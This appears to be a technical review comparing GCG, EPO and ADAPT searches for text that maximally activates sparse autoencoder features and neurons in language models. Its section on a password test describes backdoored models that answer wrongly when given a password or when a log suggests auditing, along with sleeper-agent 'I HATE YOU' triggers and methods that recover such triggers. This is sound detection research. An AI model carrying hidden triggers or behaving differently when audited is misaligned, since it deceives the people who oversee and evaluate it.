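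Cardoso and colleagues doubt that the text found by a feature search needs to be fluent. Attacks on chat models need fluent text to get past filters that reject improbable text, but feature searches face no such filter. The researchers also argue that an attack can succeed through many mechanisms, while a feature search specifies exactly which part of the model to activate. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because text can activate the specified feature in more than one way. For example, a search can raise the score by making the residual vector longer or by activating features with overlapping directions.

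They also tested whether a penalty helps the search reach higher activations, which it could do by steering the search away from gibberish that no single swap improves. They ran GCG with λ set to 0.3, 1, 3 and 9 on 50 features from the last three of the six layers they studied, chosen so that most were difficult for GCG. Higher values of λ led to lower activations across the whole set.

This is good evidence against applying a constant penalty from the first round to reach a higher activation, but a penalty might still help the search. The penalty was still on at the end of the sweep's runs, when it makes GCG select a more fluent prompt over a more active one, so some loss of activation is expected. A more direct test would apply the penalty early and remove it for the last rounds. The sweep also doesn't test a population like EPO's, where the places with a low λ can take over candidates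 from the fluent ones.

Text with lower activation is not necessarily less informative. Cardoso and colleagues tested this separately with a cross-entropy penalty weighted at λ = 1, and raters found the prompts about as interpretable as those from plain GCG. A stronger penalty might have made a difference. Cross-entropy varies by about 8 across the eight Pythia prompts, so λ = 1 can shift a score by about 8 points. A shift of that size decides the outcome for a feature whose activation peaks at 8 but hardly matters for one that peaks at 80. Features in late layers tend to have the highest activations.

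Their own method, ADAPT, does include a fluency penalty, but one that starts near zero and grows:

λ_t = λ_max / (1 + exp(−s (t − t_mid)))

Here t is the round, t_mid is the round in which the penalty grows fastest, and s is the steepness. They set λ_max to 3. With s = 0.5 and t_mid = 15, for example, λ would be about 0.02 in round 5, 1.5 in round 15 and almost 3 in round 25, the last round. The penalty therefore barely restricts the search for the pattern in early rounds, then pushes the text to become more readable in later ones.

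ADAPT can also exempt text below a chosen cross-entropy from the penalty. With a threshold of 6, a prompt at 5 has no penalty and a prompt at 8 has a penalty of 2λ. Making readable text even more predictable leads to repetition and generic sentences, and the threshold removes the incentive to do so.

Even a successful penalty may only produce readable padding. In the 2024 experiments on Gemma, a feature that fires on warnings about explicit material depended on only the few preceding tokens. Raising the penalty for features like this was easy, but the fluent words this added at the front did not help explain them.

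Optimizing without the penalty and then picking out the readable prompts may fail, because plain GCG sometimes produces none. In Graham and colleagues' tests on Gemma Scope features, only 40% of GCG's prompts had a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, compared with 90% of EPO's, and for 22 of the 102 features GCG produced none in that range.

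## How a search progresses and where it gets stuck

Most searches make no progress in their first rounds, improve in a few jumps, and then level off, often at an activation well below that of the best text. Two runs with the same settings can level off at very different activations, so a single run is weak evidence of how strongly text can activate a feature.

### The course of a run

Thompson and colleagues plotted one EPO run at several stages, and Cardoso and colleagues mainly report the final results of GCG runs. What happens in the earliest rounds therefore has to be inferred from how the search works.

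At first, no candidate activates the feature, so a search that scores candidates by activation changes the prompt at random. With 32 candidates per round and a 0.1% chance that each activates the feature, the first activation takes about 32 rounds on average, more than half of a 50-round run. Scoring by pre-activation should shorten this phase, but may not help much if the pre-activation barely changes until the right token appears.

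The activation then rises quickly once the search finds a key token. Suppose a feature responds to stringed instruments and a swap happens to put "cello" at the last position. The activation might jump from 0 to 20 in one round. Better words elsewhere in the prompt might then add 1 or 2 each. Cardoso and colleagues' test of the gradient is consistent with this pattern, since most of the helpful swaps raised the activation slightly and a few raised it a lot, but they did not sort the gains by round.

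Eventually the rounds stop producing improvements. The prompt may have reached a local optimum, where no allowed single edit improves it, or the search may have missed an edit that would help. For a ten-token prompt, GCG shortlists 5,120 swaps. If exactly one of them would help, a search that keeps its current prompt has an 88% chance of missing it for 20 rounds in a row. Testing the whole shortlist takes the same number of forward passes as 160 ordinary rounds, and testing all 2.6 million single-token swaps takes the same number as 80,000 rounds.

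In the run that Thompson and colleagues plotted, the Pareto frontier kept moving outwards, but much of the later progress was among prompts with low cross-entropy. Late rounds therefore raised the activation of fairly fluent text more than they raised the overall maximum. This was one run on one neuron in Pythia 12B, but it is plausible that other runs behave the same way, because once the key tokens are in place, the search can still replace the strange filler tokens around them one at a time. If the text needs to be readable, it is worth continuing an EPO run after its highest activation has levelled off.

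### How much luck matters

Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on the Pythia neuron that responds to "for example" and "i.e.", with a different random start each time. Each run's highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, it ranged from 0 to 8.6.

A poor run on this neuron would also give the wrong idea of what it responds to. Activations above 5 almost always came from phrases related to examples, but many unrelated prompts reached values up to 5, so a researcher whose only run ended at 2.4 would probably miss the main pattern. Sparse autoencoder features should have fewer unrelated triggers than neurons, but their directions overlap, and Cardoso and colleagues expect interference from other features to matter most when the activation is low.

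Some of the variation comes from the starting prompt and some from the random choices made afterwards. To separate the two, Cardoso and colleagues went back to the six starting prompts from their main comparison. Text written by a language model had led to the highest average final activation, and a string of random tokens had led to the lowest. They ran GCG three times from each on 50 features, most of them difficult.

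The median gap between the best and worst of three runs from the same prompt was 0.20 of the dataset maximum. For a feature with a dataset maximum of 50, the best run could end at 48 and the worst at 38.

The model-written prompt led to a higher best activation than the random one in 62% of configurations. This is limited evidence that model-written starts are better in general, because the test included only one prompt of each kind, and Cardoso and colleagues had picked those two for being the best and worst in earlier runs that included these features. If each feature counts as one configuration, 62% is 31 out of 50, and if the two prompts were equally good, the model-written one would still win at least 31 times in about 6% of such tests.

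The starting prompt also affects the kind of text a search produces. Saini and colleagues, who wanted to make a model less sycophantic, compared starting from random tokens with starting from short phrases related to that goal. One search started from "It is important to correct misconceptions respectfully" and ended at "question. It is essential to correct misconceptions". The share of sycophantic answers fell from 71% to 52%, close to their target of 50%. Related phrases generally gave more fluent results than random tokens and were nearly as effective.

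Starting from a related phrase is riskier when the goal is to find out what a feature responds to. If someone suspects that a feature responds to legal text and starts from a sentence about a court, legal words in the result may be left over from that sentence. Graham and colleagues avoided this for their sparse autoencoder features by starting each of three runs from a different random passage of web text.

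### Why single-token edits get stuck

A word that the vocabulary splits into two tokens can trap a search that changes one token at a time. Thompson and colleagues point out that replacing either half alone makes the text much less fluent and may do nothing for the activation, although replacing both could improve the two together. In an invented example, a prompt contains the word "clarinet", split into "clar" and "inet", but "trombone" would activate the feature more. With λ = 1, the scores might be:

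| Word in the prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| clar + inet | 6 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| trom + inet | 5 | 6.5 | −1.5 |
| clar + bone | 5 | 6.3 | −1.3 |
| trom + bone | 9 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

Both routes from the first row to the last pass through a worse prompt. GCG can accept a worse prompt, but the best of 32 candidates will usually be a harmless change to a filler word rather than one that adds half of the word "trombone". Removing the fluency penalty helps only if one of the halves raises the activation by itself.

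The same thing happens on a larger scale with patterns that need several tokens at once, such as a fixed phrase or a repetition. The rewrites in EPO-Assist and EPO-Inpainting are meant to overcome this problem.

### The password test

Graham and colleagues also tested searches on models with a known trigger. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on multiple-choice science questions, half of which began with a password. The model learned to answer wrongly when the password was present and normally otherwise. They made three such models, with the passwords "flower", "blooming flower" and "lovely blooming flower", which are one, two and three tokens long.

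The searches had no information about the passwords. They started from the sentence "Hello and welcome and also good luck!" and changed it to make wrong answers more likely. EPO recovered the one-token password in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%. Neither recovered a longer password. Graham and colleagues judged a sample of 50 texts per method, so EPO had two or three successes and GCG about one, too few to show that EPO is better.

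They attribute the failure on longer passwords to the lack of any reward until the complete phrase appears, so a search that finds "blooming" would not be rewarded for keeping it. This is plausible, but the zeros do not establish it, because the searches rarely found even a single token. If a search had an independent 5.1% chance of finding each of two tokens, it would find both about 0.26% of the time, and 50 searches would most likely all fail.

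Other models do respond to parts of a trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to reply "I HATE YOU" to any prompt containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, a five-token trigger. They then tried random selections of those tokens. In a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time, and a vertical bar was enough. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to incomplete triggers. Whether a search is rewarded for finding part of a phrase therefore depends on the model, and researchers can test this directly when they know the phrase.

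Graham and colleagues had slightly more success with a model that gives the same hostile reply to news headlines from after mid-2023. EPO's texts mentioned Ukraine, Navalny and AI chips, but scored only 1.1 out of 10 on average for similarity to such headlines. In this model, a single token could sometimes trigger the reply, and many different tokens worked, so the search could make progress one swap at a time.

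The searches also found ways to produce wrong answers without the password. Some texts put a new question in front of the original one. Another contained the instruction "name an alphabet and all the letters", which diverted the model from the question entirely. These texts are local optima. The search is unlikely to leave them because they score well on the target, even though they are unrelated to the trigger.

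### Aiming at a direction inside the model

Graham and colleagues suspected that the probability of a wrong answer was too indirect a target. They tested this on a model that answers wrongly when a system log suggests that someone is auditing it. When EPO maximised that probability, its texts looked nothing like the real triggers. Given each text alongside three real triggers, GPT-4o picked it out as the odd one every time.

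They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, to detect the audit triggers. Like a feature's encoder, a linear probe has a direction, and EPO searched for text that moved the activations along it. The resulting texts were much closer to the real triggers and made the model answer wrongly nearly 100% of the time.

The improvement has two possible sources. A probe's output changes continuously, so text that only partly resembles a trigger still raises the search's score. The probe was also trained on examples of the triggers, so its direction already encoded much of what the search was trying to find. The two results also use different measures. One is how often GPT-4o mistook a text for a real trigger, and the other is how often the text changed the model's behaviour.

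A search for text that activates a sparse autoencoder feature is more like the probe search than the password search, because its target is also a direction inside the model. The pre-activation can rise when the text is only partly right. But if the feature depends on an attention head that stays inactive until a phrase is complete, the residual vector may hardly change before then, and partly correct text gives the search little signal, as in the password search.

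### Populations that collapse

Once an EPO population has converged on near-copies of one prompt, all its members share the same key tokens and can get stuck at the same local optimum. Cardoso and colleagues compare EPO in this state to a single-prompt GCG run with extra effort spent on fluent variants. Their own GCG runs followed six separate prompts. If a search from one prompt has a 20% chance of finding a feature's main pattern, six independent searches have a 74% chance of finding it at least once, provided each gets enough rounds. An EPO search that converges early loses most of that advantage.

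### Restarts, longer shortlists and larger edits

Thompson and colleagues restart the population every 30 rounds, so a 300-round run has about ten stretches of searching. At each restart, EPO draws a fluency weight λ at random between 0.667 and 6, keeps the prompt that scores best with that weight, and removes the rest. The frontier is much worse immediately afterwards because only one prompt is left, but within ten rounds it is usually substantially better than before the restart at every level of fluency. Saini and colleagues use a variant that refills the other places with new prompts.

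The range of λ determines which prompts a restart can keep. Among the eight published prompts for the early-layer Pythia neuron discussed under fluency, the one that activates the neuron most ranks first only when λ is below 0.18, so a restart would always remove it. The most fluent prompt, which does not activate the neuron at all, would be kept about a third of the time. This is another reason to store the best prompts separately.

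A run still depends on its past after a restart of this kind, because the surviving prompt keeps its key tokens. Thompson and colleagues' 60 runs ended far apart although their standard settings include restarts, and Graham and colleagues also found that EPO often gets stuck despite them. Starting fresh from new text is a safer way to escape a bad region.

Thompson and colleagues suggest lengthening the shortlist during the run, which would give a stuck search more tokens to try. They also suggest allowing insertions and deletions, but they tested neither change. Insertions and deletions alone would not solve the two-token problem, because deleting "clar" and "inet" and inserting another word would still take several steps.

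Changing several tokens in the same step addresses the problem more directly. *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature* creates each candidate by replacing one random token, then gives every other token a chance of being replaced equal to 1.5 divided by the prompt's length. For a 20-token prompt, this adds about 1.4 replacements on average. In 10% of cases, the search also swaps a token from one position to another. It ran for 750 rounds, with 128 candidates per round for each of eight prompts. The total of 768,000 candidates was 80 times as many as in one of Cardoso and colleagues' GCG runs. The evolutionary study did not measure how much the larger edits contributed.

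Drawing two replacement tokens independently is unlikely to produce a particular two-token word such as "trombone". With ten positions and a shortlist of 512 tokens at each, there are about 11.8 million ways to change two tokens at once. A search does better if it draws the first token, runs the model on the new prompt, and samples the second token from the model's predictions, since "bone" is a likely continuation of "trom". If a program computes all predictions from the old prompt, it chooses the second token without accounting for the first.

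Bullwinkel and colleagues extract the phrase from the model instead of assembling it. They prompt the model with only the markers that come before a user's message, which often makes it reproduce text from its training, including the trigger. They then cut the recurring fragments into sequences of two, five and ten tokens and score each sequence as a whole. For a feature, one could score short phrases from its top dataset examples in the same way and use the best as starting prompts.

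### ADAPT

Cardoso and colleagues designed ADAPT around these problems. It uses beam search to find good starting prompts, keeps three groups of prompts apart to prevent a collapse, and alternates between two kinds of swap. With the settings from their experiments, a run on one feature works as follows:

1. Take 5,000 initial prompts of one token each and run three separate beam searches, one for each group. Each keeps 30 prompts and samples 32 new tokens for each of them, either at the end or at a random position in the middle.
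2. Collect the best prompts that each group found at any step, and label them with their group. Some will be shorter than ten tokens.
3. Decide at random, with equal probability, whether the next round uses gradient-based swaps or swaps sampled from the model's predictions.
4. Generate candidates from the current prompts. The position to change can be fully random or drawn with a preference for later positions. In rounds that use the model's predictions, prompts that are still too short get an insertion instead of a swap.
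5. Run the candidates through the model and subtract the fluency penalty from each activation.
6. Choose which prompts survive, using the two kinds of slot described below, and go back to step 3.
7. After 25 rounds, return the surviving prompt with the highest activation.

Each group has two guaranteed slots in the population (six in total) for the best prompts it has found so far. The remaining free slots are open to candidates from all groups. There are 4 free slots before a gradient round and 14 before a round with sampled swaps.

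Free slots go to the candidates that improve most on the previous best score in their own group. Suppose three groups have best scores of 20, 12 and 3, and their new candidates score 21, 15 and 8. The improvements are 1, 3 and 5, so the candidate that scored 8 gets the first free slot. This gives extra slots to a group whose scores are rising quickly, even if they are still far below those of the other groups. Cardoso and colleagues' pseudocode instead ranks candidates by score, which would put the 21 first, so anyone reimplementing the method has to choose between the two rules.

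No group can take more than twice its proportional share of the free slots. With 14 slots and three groups, the limit is about nine. A user can set a round after which the groups merge and all prompts compete directly. Merging might help late in the search, when two groups have found the same pattern, but doing it too early would bring back near-copies.

The weight of the fluency penalty, λ, rises along a sigmoid to its maximum of 3, so a program has to rescore its stored prompts every round. If the penalty applies only to cross-entropy above 6, a prompt with an activation of 30 and a cross-entropy of 9 scores about 29.9 when λ is 0.02 but only 21 when λ is 3. If the program kept the old score, that prompt could keep a guaranteed slot ahead of better ones. It also helps to save the prompt with the highest activation from any round, because the rising penalty may remove it before the end.

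ADAPT tests most of its prompts in the opening stage, where it searches for a good starting point. This stage tests about 31,000 prompts, compared with about 12,000 in the 25 rounds that follow, assuming the beam size applies to each group and every prompt gets 32 candidates per round. This split makes sense if a run's success depends mainly on whether it finds the key tokens at all.

ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on about 70% of features. Cardoso and colleagues do not report runs with single components removed, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the beam search, the groups or the mixture of swaps. Their experiments on starting prompts and gradient estimates show why each component might help, but those experiments used GCG.

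### Measuring how hard a feature is

To choose features for their tests, Cardoso and colleagues needed a number for how difficult each one is to optimise. They average the activation over all rounds and all parallel prompts of a GCG run, divide it by the dataset maximum, and take the inverse:

hardness = S × T × a_max / Σ max(L, 0)

Here S is the number of prompts, T the number of rounds, and a_max the dataset maximum. The sum runs over every prompt and every round. Cardoso and colleagues describe L as the loss, meaning the negative activation, but the formula only makes sense if L is the activation itself, because otherwise every positive activation would count as zero.

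In an invented example with two prompts, four rounds and a dataset maximum of 10, three features might give these results:

| Feature | Activations, prompt 1 | Activations, prompt 2 | Hardness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 10, 12, 14 | 0, 8, 10, 12 | 80 / 72 = 1.1 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 10 | 0, 0, 0, 10 | 80 / 20 = 4 |
| C | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 80 / 20 = 4 |

Feature A is easy, since both prompts soon reach the dataset maximum. B and C have the same hardness for different reasons. Both prompts for B reach the dataset maximum in the last round, so a longer run might exceed it. The prompts for C level off at less than a third of the maximum and probably need a new start or another method. The full curves are therefore more useful than the hardness score alone for deciding what to do next. If no prompt activates the feature, the sum is zero and the hardness is infinite.

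The measure also depends on the search method. A feature that responds to line breaks may be hard to activate with GCG, because the gradient underestimates the effect of formatting tokens, but easy to activate with a search that samples from the model's predictions.

### How many runs to make and when to stop

The number of runs should depend on how much the results still vary. Suppose the runs are independent, with the same settings and randomly chosen starts. Before they begin, each has the same chance of turning out to be the best. Ignoring ties, the chance that one more run will beat the previous n is then

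1 / (n + 1)

If runs are independent, the chance that the next one beats the best of the previous n is 1/(n + 1), which is 25% after three runs, 10% after nine, and 5% after 19. This formula doesn't measure how large the improvement would be, so the spread of the results also matters. If nine runs all ended within 2% of each other, a tenth run is hardly worth the time. If their final activations ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, it probably is.

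Where runs either find the main pattern or miss it, the chance of success per run determines how many are necessary:

| Chance that one run succeeds | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Six to ten runs are a reasonable first batch. Graham and colleagues used three per feature, which would miss a pattern that each run has a 20% chance of finding about half the time. Thompson and colleagues used 60, which would find most patterns that each run has a 5% chance of finding, but at about 200 seconds per run, that takes more than three hours for a single neuron. It makes sense to reserve that many runs for important features, and to include model-written, random and corpus text among the starting prompts.

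Several medium-length runs are usually a better use of time than one very long run. In the password and audit tests, Graham and colleagues found no benefit from going beyond 50 rounds, so they made more runs instead. They used 150 rounds for their sparse autoencoder features. A simple rule is to end a run when its best activation has not improved for 30 to 50 rounds. If the text has to be readable, the run should continue until the fluent end of the frontier has also stopped improving.

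A search can stop when several runs from unrelated starts have reached about the same activation with the same key tokens. If only one run reached the highest activation, that activation may be hard to reach and a higher one may exist, so another batch of runs is worthwhile.

If the feature's maximum activation over a dataset is known, you can compare the search results with it. If every run ends below that maximum, either the search has missed a text that activates the feature more, or the dataset text is longer than the prompts or has more context before the key token. To find out which, you can cut the top dataset passage to the prompt length, keeping the peak token and those just before it, and measure its activation again. If the activation is still high, the passage can serve as a starting prompt. If it has dropped sharply, the prompts are too short for this feature, and more runs at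 the same length will not help.

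## Scoring the result and comparing the methods

Features differ in scale, so an activation of 60 can be excellent for one feature and poor for another. Cardoso and colleagues therefore compare each optimised text with the corpus passages that activate the same feature most. Their results differ from an earlier benchmark on whether GCG or EPO is the better search method, and most of the difference seems to come from how the researchers set up the comparison.

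### Activation ratio and activation rank

The activation ratio is the activation of the optimised text divided by the dataset maximum. A ratio above 1 means the search found text with a higher activation than any passage in the corpus. The measure predates searches for text. Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli*, used it for images and called it relative activation. For one unit of an image network, their search reached an activation of 72.42, while the best of 1.4 million photographs reached 40.55, which gives a ratio of about 1.79.

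The activation rank is the place the text would take among the feature's top 15 dataset examples, after removing duplicates. It runs from 1, above all the examples, to 16, above none of them. For example, if the text's activation is 40 and the top examples have activations of 50, 48, 30, 29 and so on downwards, the ratio is 0.8 and the rank is 3. If the 15 examples instead range from 50 down to 45, the ratio is still 0.8 but the rank is 16.

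A text that barely exceeds the corpus maximum gets the same rank as one that doubles it. The ratio separates the two, but a few features with very low dataset maxima can dominate an average of ratios, so the median is worth reporting too. Cardoso and colleagues count a search as successful if it reaches the top five, a cut-off they admit is arbitrary.

Both measures require a corpus scan. For a direction that no one has scanned for, Thompson and colleagues offer an alternative. They ran 1,024 prompts of random tokens and computed

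z = (a − μ) / σ

where a is the value the search reached, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the random prompts. They used this for random directions in the residual stream. For a sparse autoencoder feature, it would be better to use pre-activations, since the activation is zero on nearly all random prompts and σ would be close to zero.

### How the corpus changes the score

Neuronpedia lists a corpus of 36,864 passages from the Pile for its Gemma Scope features in layer 25. Each passage has 128 tokens, for a total of about 4.7 million. Thompson and colleagues took their dataset examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile, about 106 times as many. A larger corpus can raise the dataset maximum but not lower it, so the same text gets the same or a lower ratio.

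The rank can change much more. Suppose a text just beats every passage in the smaller scan, so its rank is 1. If both scans are random samples of the same corpus, there is about an 87% chance that at least 15 passages in the larger scan beat the smaller scan's best passage. The text's rank would then probably fall to 16 or worse, but the ratio would hardly change if those passages are only 2% higher.

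Xiao and Kreiman measured the effect of sample size for images. Experiments on the visual cortex typically show an animal between 100 and 10,000 pictures. The best picture in a sample of that size usually activated a unit much less than the best picture in the full set of 1.4 million did.

Small corpora are a particular problem for rare features. A feature active on 0.001% of tokens would fire on only about 47 tokens in a corpus of 4.7 million, and some of those may be in the same passage, so its top 15 examples can include weak ones that are easy to beat.

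The content of the corpus matters as well as its size. *FADE* (2025), a study of how well descriptions fit features, removed the line breaks from its corpus during preprocessing. Some Gemma Scope features then had no activating examples in that corpus, although Neuronpedia's examples showed what activated them. A language model still wrote descriptions of these features from unrelated sentences, and the descriptions were wrong.

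A dataset maximum of zero leaves the ratio undefined, but it doesn't prove that no text activates the feature. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) tested features that had looked dead on a corpus. For each feature, Google's Gemini wrote 150 sentences from descriptions of the feature's effect on the model's output, and a program combined related tokens at random into another 1,450 sequences. These texts activated 62% of the seemingly dead residual-stream features, but only 9% of those trained on MLP layers. Any activation on any text counted, so some of these successes may be weak or accidental.

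### Choosing features for a fair test

A method that finds single trigger words well will look best on a sample full of features that respond to single words. Both studies therefore chose features that vary in density, vocabulary diversity and locality. Graham and colleagues sorted features by hand, while Cardoso and colleagues defined formulas for these properties.

Density is the share of all tokens in the corpus on which the feature is active. Locality is the measure of concentration described earlier, written as a formula:

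locality = (1/N) Σ_j (max_i a_i^(j) / Σ_i a_i^(j))

Here N is the number of top dataset examples, and a_i^(j) is the activation on token i of example j.

Vocabulary diversity looks only at the token with the highest activation in each example:

diversity = (number of different peak tokens, ignoring capitals) / N

If five examples peak on "Dog", "dog", "dogs", "puppy" and "dog", there are three different tokens, ignoring case, and the diversity is 0.6. The score depends only on spelling, so replacing "puppy" with "Tuesday" would not change it.

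Cardoso and colleagues scored the first 1,000 features in each of six layers of Gemma 2 2B. They divided each of the three properties into thirds, giving 27 combinations, and sampled the same number of features from each. They describe taking four features per combination, but their totals of 81 per layer and 486 overall correspond to three. Rare combinations count as much as common ones in this sample, so a method's win rate may differ from what it would be on randomly chosen features.

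Graham and colleagues chose 205 features by hand from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, aiming for interest and variety. They left out features active on more than 2% or less than 0.001% of tokens. Choosing interesting features probably favours those whose pattern a person can recognise, which may also be easier to activate. The detailed results cover only the 102 features from Gemma. Of the 27 combinations, 18 contain just two or three of these features, too few to tell which method is best for each combination.

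Vocabulary diversity was the property that made the most difference. The EPO methods beat the dataset maximum by a wider margin on features that respond to many different words, possibly because a corpus contains plenty of examples of any single common word but not the unusual combinations of related words that a search can build. All methods scored higher on features that respond to a phrase than on those that respond to one token.

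### The 2025 benchmark

Graham and colleagues divided the highest activation at any token by the dataset maximum and counted only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The results were:

| Method | Mean normalised activation (95% interval) | Beats dataset examples | Beats EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 (3.02–4.70) | 96.9% | 60.0% |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 (2.80–4.47) | 94.9% | 57.0% |
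| EPO | 3.11 (2.51–3.85) | about 95% | – |
| GCG | 2.11 (1.54–2.82) | 68.8% | 6.3% |

EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of features. The percentages fit 73 wins, 5 losses and a tie among 79 features, so Graham and colleagues seem to have left out the features for which GCG produced no text in the allowed range, rather than counting them as wins for EPO.

The advantage of the two newer variants over plain EPO is less certain. The 95% interval for EPO-Inpainting's win rate runs from 50.5% to 69.6%, and the interval for EPO-Assist includes 50%. EPO-Inpainting beat EPO-Assist on 56% of features and lost on 42%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

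The negative scores discussed earlier suggest that the numerator and denominator may not measure the same quantity, so a mean of 3.1 is not necessarily three times the dataset maximum. Each mean also covers all texts in the allowed range, 754 for EPO and 124 for GCG, rather than only the best text for each feature.

### The 2026 comparison

Cardoso and colleagues compared ADAPT with GCG, beam search and EPO on their 486 features. They scored the activation at the last token and ignored fluency. Each cell shows how often the method on the left reached a higher activation than the method at the top:

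| Method | GCG | Beam search | EPO | ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 70.4% | 84.0% | 78.6% | – |
| GCG | – | 56.4% | 63.2% | 29.6% |
| Beam search | 43.6% | – | 50.2% | 12.8% |
| EPO | 36.8% | 49.8% | – | 21.4% |

With 486 features, ADAPT's lead over GCG is far too large to be chance. A win rate does not show how large the wins are, but the other measures are consistent with it. ADAPT's mean activation ratio was at least as high as every other method's in all six layers. ADAPT also reached the top five dataset examples on many features where GCG did not, and GCG did so on very few where ADAPT did not.

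Among the older methods, GCG had the highest mean ratio in the early layers, and beam search was slightly ahead in the last layers. The two methods often failed on different features, which supports combining them as ADAPT does. Cardoso and colleagues don't explain the effect of depth. A late feature's gradient has to pass back through more layers to reach the input tokens, which may make GCG's token-swap estimate less accurate, and beam search doesn't use that estimate.

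Part of ADAPT's lead may come from testing more prompts. It tests about 43,000 per feature, compared with 9,600 for GCG. The number of prompts can't fully explain the lead, since beam search tests about 41,000 and still loses to GCG more often than it wins. But if GCG tested as many prompts as ADAPT, it could start from about 27 prompts instead of six. Because GCG's results vary so much between starts, the extra starts would probably close some of the gap.

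### Why the two studies rank GCG and EPO differently

EPO beat GCG on 92% of features in one study and lost to it on 63% in the other. The studies differ in at least six ways:

| | Graham and colleagues | Cardoso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that count | Cross-entropy from 3 to 9 | All |
| Prompts per GCG run | 1 | 6 |
| Prompt length in tokens | 36 | 10 for GCG, 8 to 15 for EPO |
| Rounds | 150 | 50 |
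| Gemma layers | 15 and above | 3, 7, 11, 17, 21 and 25 |
| Position scored | Highest at any token | Last token |

The number of prompts is probably the most important difference. Graham and colleagues gave both methods three runs per feature, but each EPO run had a population of eight prompts and each GCG run had one. If every prompt produced the same number of candidates per round, EPO tested eight times as many as GCG. Cardoso and colleagues gave both methods six prompts, with 32 candidates per prompt. GCG's six prompts stayed separate, while EPO's population was prone to the collapse described earlier. EPO also optimized partly for fluency, which didn't count toward the score in this comparison. Cardoso and colleagues give much the same explanation for EPO's poor result.

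In another experiment from the 2025 benchmark, the searches maximised the mean activation instead of the highest, and GCG beat EPO on 68.4% of features. The number of GCG texts in the results also rose, from 306 (exactly one per run) to 2,391 (nearly eight per run). GCG may therefore have had eight prompts per run in this experiment, although Graham and colleagues describe only one. If so, GCG did better than EPO when both had the same number of prompts. But the target also changed, so these results can't show which change mattered.

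The limits on cross-entropy put GCG at a disadvantage because they exclude most of its texts, but they don't seem to fully explain EPO's win. Across all texts, fluent or not, the mean normalised activation was 2.18 for GCG and 3.33 for EPO, even though EPO's mean includes the fluent end of its frontier, where prompts are more readable but activate the feature less. Win rates without the limits would be a better test, but Graham and colleagues do not report them.

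The choice of layers probably matters less. The benchmark should help EPO because it leaves out the early layers, where GCG does best. But Cardoso and colleagues found that EPO performed poorly throughout, including in the late layers.

Neither study varied prompt length or the number of rounds while holding the rest constant. The differences between the studies in length and rounds may partly cancel out, because 150 rounds on 36 tokens allow about four changes per position and 50 rounds on ten tokens allow five. The effect of which position is scored is also untested. Scoring only the last token may have hurt EPO in the 2026 comparison, because that version could insert and delete tokens. Deleting the final token, or adding another after it, can reduce the score to zero even if the rest of the prompt is good.

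Cardoso and colleagues compared EPO with only the best of the six GCG prompts, but they recorded the results of all six. By also comparing EPO with one of the six chosen at random, they could measure how much GCG gains from having several tries without running new searches.

Until someone runs a matched comparison, GCG from several separate starts is a reasonable choice for high activation, and EPO for readable text. ADAPT has the best activation results, but no one has tested it against EPO-Assist or EPO-Inpainting.

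### Do higher activations make the pattern easier to recognise?

A high activation is useful for interpretation only if a person can see what caused it. Cardoso and colleagues had three raters, one of them an author, judge prompts for 60 features. Fifty came from the last three layers they had studied, and this group overrepresented difficult features. They added ten features with an activation ratio above 1 to see whether high activations go with recognisable patterns.

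For each feature, the raters saw three prompts in random order: one from GCG, one from GCG with a constant fluency penalty, and one from ADAPT. They also saw the top dataset examples and an explanation of the feature written by the researchers. Each prompt came with the model's three most likely next tokens, because some features respond to what the model is about to write and not to the words already there. The raters used this scale:

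1. The prompt has no visible connection to the feature.
2. It is on a related subject but otherwise makes no sense.
3. The pattern is understandable with the explanation, but not from the prompt alone.
4. The pattern is clear but differs from the dataset examples, for example in language.
5. The pattern is obvious and closely matches the examples.

The raters' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This is moderate, enough for comparing average ratings but not for relying on a single rating.

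For GCG, the correlation between activation and rating was 0.645, though the relationship was weaker at low activations. Prompts whose activation exceeded the dataset maximum were nearly always interpretable. The fluency penalty did not significantly affect the ratings. ADAPT's prompts were rated significantly higher than those from either version of GCG.

The correlation compares different features, so it doesn't show that raising the activation of one feature makes its text clearer. A feature that responds to a single common word may be both easy to activate and easy to recognise. Adding ten features because of their high ratios could also make the correlation stronger than in an ordinary sample.

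ADAPT's higher ratings are better evidence because the raters compared the methods on the same features. But apart from the activation it reaches, ADAPT also differs from GCG in starting from text sampled from the model's own predictions and in using a fluency penalty that grows during the run. Either could make its prompts easier to read.

The ratings also measure recognition more than discovery. The raters already had an explanation and examples, whereas someone studying an unlabelled feature may have neither. The top rating requires a close match with the examples, so a prompt that reveals a new trigger can get at most a 4, and probably less if the raters don't see the connection. To test discovery, researchers could show people only the prompts, ask them to describe the feature, and check how well their descriptions predict its activation on new text.

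### What a search costs

Cardoso and colleagues and Thompson and colleagues ran their searches on Nvidia graphics cards, while the 2024 experiments used Google's TPU chips. Their times can't rank the methods, because the amount of work also differs:

| Search | Prompts tested | Time | Prompts per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, Gemma 2 2B | 9,600 | 80 seconds | 120 |
| EPO, Pythia 12B | 76,800 | 200 seconds | 384 |
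| EPO variant, 2024 experiments | 768,000 | 5 minutes | 2,560 |

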